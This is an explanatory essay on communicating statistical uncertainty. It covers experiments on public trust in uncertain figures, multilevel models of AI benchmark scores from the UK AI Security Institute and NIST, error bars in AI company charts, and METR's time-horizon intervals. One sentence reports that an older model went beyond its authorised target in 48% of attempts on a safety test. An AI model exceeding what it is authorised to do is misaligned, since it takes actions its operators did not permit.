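Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear that the public will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. For example, some read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also read either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

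On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no uncertainty stated, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was the same with the range as without it, and slightly lower with the sentence.

van der Bles and colleagues then combined the results of their first four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations.

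| | Range with an estimate | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

Someone who learns that a figure is uncertain should rely on it a little less, and AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* treats the small loss of trust in the number as the right response. The results also held for immigration, a contested subject. In a nationally representative sample of about 1,050 people, those with negative views of immigration trusted migration figures less in general, but they didn't react differently to the uncertainty.

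The fifth experiment briefly surveyed 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment on the BBC News website. Some had read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. The readers who chose to answer already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a less trusting audience.

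Some numerical formats did reduce trust. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" made no significant difference to trust in the number. Writing the same range as "±99,000", or giving the range without the 116,000, lowered trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The "±" format did not significantly reduce trust in the migration experiment, but printing the estimate with both ends of the range is safest.

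None of the formats increased trust, whereas the road-salting students trusted forecasts more when they included probabilities. The students had repeatedly seen the forecasts miss, while these readers saw one number and never learned whether it was right. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles suggests that presenting uncertain numbers as certain may cause resentment if people later feel misled. The effect of unlucky errors in the Bank of England's experiment is consistent with this idea, although that experiment measured predictions, not trust.

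The second experiment, with 877 people, best supports the claim that readers treat ranges as noise. Van der Bles and colleagues made the range around the unemployment figure half as wide for some readers and twice as wide for others, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers noticed the range but took little from its size, which is an extreme form of the variance neglect that Vivalt and Coville looked for among officials. However, readers had no percentage and no other figure to compare the range with, so they had little chance of judging whether it was wide.

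People do respond to the width of a range in other settings. Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025), in *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, an early draft, showed households in the United States and Germany professional inflation forecasts with narrow or wide bands. On average, people moved further towards a forecast with a narrow band. Nearly all of the difference arose because more people changed their answer when the band was narrow. Those who changed it moved by similar amounts in both groups, though this comparison is imperfect because the people who reacted to a wide band tended to be those whose own expectation was far from the forecast. Still, the results suggest that some readers use the width to decide whether to consider a result at all, whereas under Bayes' rule they would give an imprecise result less weight.

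Eva and colleagues also gave some households the average forecast with no band. These households reacted about as strongly as those who saw a narrow band. A committee that receives a score without an interval may likewise treat it as precise, even if it is based on very few attempts.

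## Multilevel models of benchmark scores at the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, free software that fits multilevel Bayesian models to AI test results. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Both offer methods for putting better ranges on test scores when benchmark attempts come in groups, which can make the usual margin of error much too small.

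### How much 1,000 attempts are worth

Suppose testers give an AI model 50 tasks and let it try each one 20 times. It succeeds on half of the 1,000 attempts. If every attempt were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points

An AI model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the second success adds little information. Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-task correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, when all tasks are equally hard, to 1, when the AI model either always passes or always fails a given task.

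Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance of the score = between-task variance / number of tasks + within-task variance / number of attempts

A pass/fail result with a 50% success rate has a total variance of 0.25. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, half of it (0.125) lies between tasks and half within them:

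0.125/50 + 0.125/1,000 ≈ 0.0026

A sample of only about 95 independent attempts (0.25/0.0026) would give the same variance, and this number is the effective sample size. The true margin of error is therefore about 10 points instead of 3.

The table spends the same 1,000 attempts in different ways.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 95 | ±10 points |
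| 100 | 10 | 182 | ±7 points |
| 250 | 4 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Even if testers repeated the original 50 tasks indefinitely, the effective sample size would not exceed 100. The same kind of limit applied to adding cameras on the Bardi Jawi reefs.

A correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same question is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their AI models 64 times on each question. They found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that often need tools such as web search, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. Treating attempts as independent is an easy mistake to make, and the same paper recommends a formula for confidence intervals that does so. With the paper's 50 FRAMES questions, 64 attempts at each, a success rate of 50% and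 a correlation of 0.6, that formula gives a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 11.

Accounting for grouping widens intervals less when the groups are small and the results within them are only weakly correlated. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals in pairs, with six pairs in each group. Taking the groups into account widened the confidence intervals for four AI models by 11% to 27%, and all 10,000 reruns of the analysis gave the same ranking of the models.

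### A HiBayES model and its results

Luettgau and colleagues describe test data with several levels: attempts within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains such as coding. HiBayES can estimate all the levels together, for several AI models at once. Written out in words, one of its equations is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = overall mean + AI model + domain + benchmark

The probability that a given AI model correctly answers a question from a given benchmark is p. Each AI model has its own domain terms, and each domain has its own benchmark terms. The software estimates how widely each kind of term varies, which determines how strong the partial pooling is. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore slightly lowers the estimate for the other.

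Luettgau and colleagues applied this equation to two AI models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark with 1,000 questions, the 95% credible intervals were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions, they were 75–78% for Claude and 80–83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was better on both, and a conventional significance test led to the same conclusion.

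In a simpler example, Claude answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly (95% credible interval 44–49%) and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions (83–85%). Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are almost the same, at 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning. The multilevel model made little difference because each domain had more than a thousand questions, with one attempt at each. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars for these scores are misleadingly narrow, but they compare bars showing one standard error with 95% credible intervals.

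Grouping made much more difference to the combined score. A plain average of all the answers puts Claude at about 78%, because 84% of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel model puts Claude midway between its reasoning and coding scores, at roughly two thirds. The better summary depends on how much the reader cares about coding.

The coding score has the same problem. DS-1000 supplied 1,000 of the 1,257 questions, and Claude got about 37% of those right, so it must have scored roughly 85% on the other coding benchmark. Weighting the two benchmarks equally would raise the coding score from 47% to about 61%, far outside the 44–49% interval. Luettgau and colleagues left the benchmark level out of this example to keep it simple. A committee that saw only "47%, 44–49%" could not tell how much the result depended on the mix of questions.

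Luettgau and colleagues recommend multilevel models especially for small datasets, with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is also where the prior matters most. In the two-domain example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or only about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate, while the real gap was 37 points. Thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. But if the standard deviation had stayed near 0.1, the estimate for a domain with 20 answers would have put a weight of only about 5% on those answers and 95% on the overall mean. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to check what a prior implies before using it, and a committee considering a small dataset should ask for the result of that check.

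Their third example is closer to the tests a release committee worries about. Four AI models attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, with 10 attempts at each task in each setting. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A standard model of success rates fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. A parameter φ controls how widely these rates vary. The within-task correlation is 1/(1 + φ), so a φ of 1 gives the 0.5 used above. This version fitted the data better. Buran and Čadek found the same in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, using a mathematics benchmark and a test of tool use.

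The GAIA analysis also estimated the effect of letting an AI model reason longer before it answers. Of the two OpenAI models, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues advise treating two AI models as different if their credible intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The equivalence criterion could mislead a committee. Suppose the current model has an interval of 58–62% on a dangerous task, and testers have tried the new one so few times that its interval is 30–90%. The two models would count as equivalent even though nobody knows whether the new one is more dangerous. Testing the new model less would make a finding of equivalence more likely.

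### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a benchmark score could represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions that the benchmark might have contained.

The two need different intervals. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so differences between them add no uncertainty and only the luck of each attempt remains. In the example with 50 tasks, the margin of error is

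1.96 × √(0.125 / 1,000) ≈ 2 points

The margin for generalized accuracy is the 10 points calculated earlier, because another 50 tasks could have been easier or harder. The textbook margin of 3 points is too wide for benchmark accuracy and much too narrow for generalized accuracy. NIST points out in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

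A release committee usually needs generalized accuracy, because people who misuse a model won't limit themselves to a benchmark's tasks. But the wider interval is right only if the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the tasks that matter. Benchmark writers choose questions they can write and mark, and no formula corrects for that selection.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, the same broad family as the HiBayES equation. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The added precision comes from extra assumptions about how abilities and question difficulties vary. NIST says that the model must be well specified and that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. A committee should want confirmation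 of these checks, because a narrow interval from a poorly specified model is worse than a wide one.

Analysts can fit mixed models with or without priors, and neither the announcement nor the abstract specifies how Keller and colleagues fitted theirs. NIST calls its ranges 95% confidence intervals, which suggests a non-Bayesian method, so they may not be credible intervals.

The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple data tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table questions, the AI models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, they more often gave a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Testers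 who want a more precise score for the first group need more questions, whereas repeating the existing questions would help more with the second.

### Multilevel models against the cluster bootstrap

Analysts can also account for grouping without a prior by using a cluster bootstrap. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep all the attempts at each one. They calculate the score, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), such intervals become erratic when samples are small and success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

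*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the cluster bootstrap with multilevel Bayesian models and two methods that ignore grouping. The methods that ignored grouping gave biased scores, which could make AI models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap allowed for grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The multilevel models gave the most stable results on the benchmark of multi-step tasks, where their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

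Stable estimates are useful to a committee that has to decide after a few expensive attempts, because they are less likely to change sharply when more results arrive. But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Partial pooling stabilizes estimates from scarce data by design, and an analyst who ignored the data and reported the prior would get perfectly stable results. The paper also promotes the HiBayES package, so a comparison by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

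A stricter test is to simulate AI models with known success rates and count how often each 95% interval contains the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports such a test for several simpler methods. On pass/fail questions, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% of the time with 100. A Bayesian bootstrap did slightly worse, at 61% and 88%, so using a Bayesian method does not guarantee accurate intervals. Both methods did better on data from real evaluations, where their intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time with 15 questions and about 95% of the time with 100. *Position* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2025) found that textbook error bars are also usually far too small with fewer than a few hundred results.

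### What the interval leaves out

Even an interval with perfect coverage only describes how the AI model would perform on similar questions under the same test conditions, so it can't correct a score that is wrong for other reasons.

One of these is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. In September 2026, OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39% on it, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But if a model passes all 100 tasks in a benchmark, the 95% interval reaches down only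 to about 96%, so a reader would not expect a score as low as 39%.

NIST has started a programme that tests AI models on data their developers never see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

Weak elicitation is a more dangerous error for a release committee because it makes an AI model look safer than it is on a hazardous task. It occurs when testers fail to get the AI model's best performance, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too little time to reason. In the GAIA example, testing o3-mini only at low effort could have produced a narrow interval around a score that was too low. A multilevel model can estimate the effects only of settings that the testers tried.

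Benchmark tasks may also differ from real use. Scholars at a Princeton research centre told NIST about their own study of 14 AI models across more than 500 benchmark runs. They described the findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and results in deployment.

Testers could report a rating of these problems next to the interval, much as Pescott and colleagues put a coloured bar beside their plant trends to warn of bias. The rating would be a judgement, but it would show the committee that the interval does not include all the uncertainty.

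### Error bars on company charts

AI companies' error bars usually show one standard error on each side of the score, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, an article by Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

The shorter bars make differences look more certain than they are. Suppose two AI models are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. Their bars won't overlap if the scores differ by more than 6 points. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so this will happen about 16% of the time. With 95% intervals, it would happen less than 1% of the time.

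Some companies don't make clear what their error bars show. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe either a standard error or a confidence interval. "Within problems" suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars describe benchmark accuracy, and in the 50-task example they would extend at most 2 points on each side, compared with a margin of 10 points for similar tasks.

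The results tables in OpenAI's announcement give single scores without ranges. According to a note under the tables, each score is "the maximum at any effort", which pushes the numbers up. If five effort settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the best of the five would on average be about 4 points too high. The tables also report that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one safety test, while the older model did so 48% of the time, but they don't give the number of attempts. Even zero violations in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

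Anthropic's document on the Mythos 5.1 model describes a small drop in one accuracy score as "within error bars". Vellum, a software company, reports that Anthropic's results for the closely related Fable 5.1 include standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific investigations. OpenAI's table lists scores on the same benchmark of 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. If both scores have standard errors of that size, the 95% margin for the difference is between about 10 and 12.5 points, so Astra's 12-point lead could be slightly larger or smaller than the margin. Comparing the models task by task would probably give a narrower margin. OpenAI's table alone doesn't show that the lead might be so close to the margin of error.

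*Claude Fable 5.1*, from the independent tester Vals AI, gives a "±" for most of the model's scores, including "±0.00" for a score of 100.00%. The textbook formula gives this result whenever an AI model answers every question correctly, even if there were only ten questions. Another score, 63.33%, also has "±0.00". No benchmark is large enough to make the sampling error that small, so the figure must measure something else there, perhaps the spread between repeated runs.

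Error bars of any kind are still unusual. Arawjo cites a review of 445 AI benchmark papers, only 16% of which ran any statistical test.

### The missing tests on readers

The paper by Luettgau and colleagues, NIST's announcement and the ICML paper are all about how well a method estimates a score. Luettgau and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood their intervals or made different decisions because of them, and neither NIST's announcement nor the ICML paper's abstract mentions such a test.

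Arawjo draws on experiments with readers, but these used general charts, not AI results. In 2014, Correll and Gleicher found that people treated values inside the bar of a bar chart as likelier than values just above it, and treated the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible. People judged uncertainty more accurately from shading that fades out. Arawjo therefore proposes drawing the 95% interval as a solid block, with shading beyond it that fades towards the limits of the 99.9% interval. Similar shading had mixed results with users of the UK's farm emissions figures, so AI evaluators should test it on their own readers before adopting it.

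Some HiBayES output would be hard for a committee to use in any format. The chart for the GAIA example shows the effects of reasoning effort in log-odds. An effect of 0.5 raises a success rate from 50% to 62%, but from 5% to only 8%. Few officials could do that conversion in their heads, but an analyst can do it for them. The software produces thousands of draws from the posterior, so the analyst can also report an exceedance probability, which is closer to what the road-salting students had when they made better choices.

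## METR's time horizons and their wide error bars

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and gives each result a 95% confidence interval. Many non-statisticians read its chart of the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The intervals are very wide, and METR has publicly discussed how much it trusts them.

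An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It indicates how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

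### From timed tasks to an interval

METR estimates a time horizon in five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of tasks it has no valid times and uses an expert's figure.
2. The AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
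3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.
5. To get the interval, METR uses the cluster bootstrap from the previous section with more levels. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again each time.

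METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to tasks from large families.

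In December 2025 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes. Together, these two estimates imply a very gently sloping curve, with a β of about 0.58. On this curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

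### Why the upper end is so wide

A gentle slope makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% instead of 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, and the slope had stayed the same, its horizon would have doubled to 9 hours 38 minutes.

METR had too few long tasks to measure the success rate on them precisely. The suite it used in December had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people 8 hours or more. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, a success rate near 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Repeating the tasks would help only a little. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time and failed another third every time.

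The lower end of the interval is more certain because METR has many shorter tasks. To estimate the upper end precisely, METR needs tasks so long that the model usually fails them. Some bootstrap samples happen to contain mostly the long tasks that the model solved. In those samples, the fitted curve falls to 50% success far beyond the longest task in the suite, so the horizon depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

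Very easy tasks can distort the result too. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a minute or two, so a few careless failures make the fitted slope gentler. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its estimated time horizon was 9 hours instead of 12.

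Adding long tasks takes a lot of work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post criticising the chart, one contributor writes that collecting an incomplete set of human completion times for two of the task collections had already taken several researcher-years.

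### The January 2026 suite and later estimates

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced the change, gave Opus 4.5 a slightly longer horizon and a much narrower interval. The interval for Opus 4.6, which came out in February, was wide again.

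| AI model | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.5, January 2026 suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.6, first estimate | about 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 6.8 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected in March 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 98 hours lies more than three times beyond the data.

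The new suite also offers a rough check on the old intervals. METR compares old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is a November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This agreement is weaker evidence for the old intervals than it seems, because the two suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than estimates from independent suites. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and bootstrapping the old tasks could not have accounted for that difference.

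When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a warning on the page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Readers can understand that warning without knowing statistics, and it is probably more useful than an interval that extends to several days.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used new tasks that were much longer and harder and had checkable answers. On these tasks, it put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also tested work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that AI models designed new evaluations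 for METR, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

### Readers who used the point estimate

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, gave GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes, ahead of 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 92 for OpenAI's o3. The post left out METR's intervals, which were 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and 48 to 235 for Grok 4, both much wider than GPT-5's 27-minute lead. Five months later, the new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 76 minutes.

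The first reply used another point estimate, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as "strong evidence" against AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid progress. The writer did not expect any model that year to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. That was right, since Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes on the same measure in December. Ignoring an interval does no harm when the true value would have to be eight times the estimate to change the conclusion.

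News stories also focused on the size of the number. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 "broke all previous records". This was probably true. All the models attempt the same tasks, so METR can compare two models more precisely than it could from their separate intervals. The size of the jump was much less certain. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a few machine-learning problems that the model had solved unusually well.

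In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leading models could complete tasks that take an expert "about a full working week". A 40-hour week is about 50% longer than METR's 27 hours, but Faisal took the phrase from a report in *The Information*, and it may refer to a different result. The phrase also omits that the model completes tasks of that length only half the time.

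Other readers used the trend in the horizons instead of a single model's figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, relied partly on how quickly horizons were doubling to forecast when AI will match people at most work. This is a better use of the data because the trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results with different treatments of those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people could multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

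The trend is also uncertain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* concluded from the January update that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which it took as a sign of short timelines. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. This means they grew about 7 times a year, with a range from 5 to 11. Counting only models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17 times a year, so the choice of starting date can move the estimate well outside that range.

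### Readers who argued from the interval

Some critics thought METR itself gave the interval too little prominence. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes "egregious confidence intervals" that the chart "misleadingly hides". One of the testers replied in the comments that the intervals were large but questioned the word "egregious". Another commenter pointed out that METR could have reported a range of one standard error, as AI companies often do. For the first Opus 4.5 estimate, that range would be very roughly 3 to 10 hours.

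*How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about national competition and research priorities from only 14 tasks in the range that mattered in 2025, between one and four hours. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. Its failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down. A bootstrap can show how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks, but every resample uses the same type of curve, so a reader can't tell from the interval that the curve fits badly.

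Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, agreed with the critics about precision in a January 2026 note for METR, writing that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are. Kwa wrote "we mean those error bars" about the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and its interval, and admitted to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. Kwa considers the long-run trend the paper's most important result.

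*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revises a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. METR had since estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, quoted the interval and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Cotra still raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks.

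Cotra roughly followed Bayes' rule by starting from a stated forecast and combining an imprecise result with other evidence. The other readers may have shown variance neglect, but they are a handful of people who chose to write online. Nobody has randomly given some readers METR's chart with intervals and others the same chart without them.

### The difference between a bootstrap and a belief

METR's first published result for Opus 4.5 had an interval that extended to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR added that this upper limit probably did not reflect the model's real abilities, and that it would be surprised by a true horizon of more than 20 hours. It based this judgment on evidence that the bootstrap did not use: its experience of using the model, the model's performance on particular tasks (some of them outside the suite), and the model's scores on other benchmarks.

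This is consistent with Kwa's remark that METR means its error bars. Kwa explains that if METR drew a harder set of tasks, its code would give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes 2.5% of the time. That describes how much the estimate would vary with the tasks, whereas METR's remark about 20 hours describes what its staff believed about Opus 4.5. A committee that took the upper limit as METR's plausible worst case would have been wrong, and the surveys by Lytsy and colleagues suggest that most committees would make this mistake.

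A credible interval with a reasoned prior is meant to express an analyst's belief. We can illustrate this roughly by treating the December result as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with the same overall width as METR's interval. One analyst expects little change from the previous record of just under 3 hours, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and centres the prior on 3 hours. Another thinks progress is speeding up and centres the prior on 8 hours. Both allow for being wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

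| Centre of the prior (95% range) | Posterior estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability of a horizon above 8 h | Probability of a horizon above 20 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h (1 to 9 h) | 3.7 h | 1.7 to 8.4 h | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 8 h (2.7 to 24 h) | 6.4 h | 2.8 to 14 h | 29% | 0.3% |

The analysts' best estimates differ, and METR's later figure of 5 hours 20 minutes lies between them. Both analysts would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, as METR was, and both could state how probable they think it is.

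### Whether anyone would accept the prior

People would dispute the prior, and the table shows that the choice of prior can change the decision. Suppose a release committee restricts a model if there is more than a 10% chance that its time horizon exceeds a set limit. Both priors lead to the same decision if the limit is 20 hours, but if it is 8 hours, the committee would release the model under the first prior and restrict it under the second.

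Forecasts for Mythos Preview show how much such priors can differ. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared earlier models' horizons with their general capability scores and predicted 16 hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used a similar method with a capability index from Anthropic and predicted 33.8 hours, revised from 40.3 after Anthropic published new data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the horizon was likely more than 40 hours, because the model had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert at least that long. METR's tasks could not determine the horizon above 16 hours, so a credible interval for Mythos Preview would have depended heavily on which forecast the analyst trusted.

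Anyone can use METR's public data and code to reproduce its bootstrap interval without agreeing on a forecast. But the interval still depends on choices that readers could dispute. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also estimated that 80% of the experts' figures for task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The bootstrap treats all task lengths as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including their uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%.

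Until March 2026, METR's software applied a kind of prior by mistake. It penalised steep curves, which is mathematically the same as giving the slope a normal prior centred on zero. That prior made no sense, since a slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried pulling each model's slope towards the average slope, as partial pooling would. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the pull grew stronger, and were best when all the models shared a single slope. Analysts can therefore settle some disputes about priors by testing them against data.

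Nguyen and Fithian also used a single slope, in a multilevel model that gives each task its own difficulty. The model predicted held-out results better than the simpler curve, but they fitted it without priors, so it doesn't produce credible intervals. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

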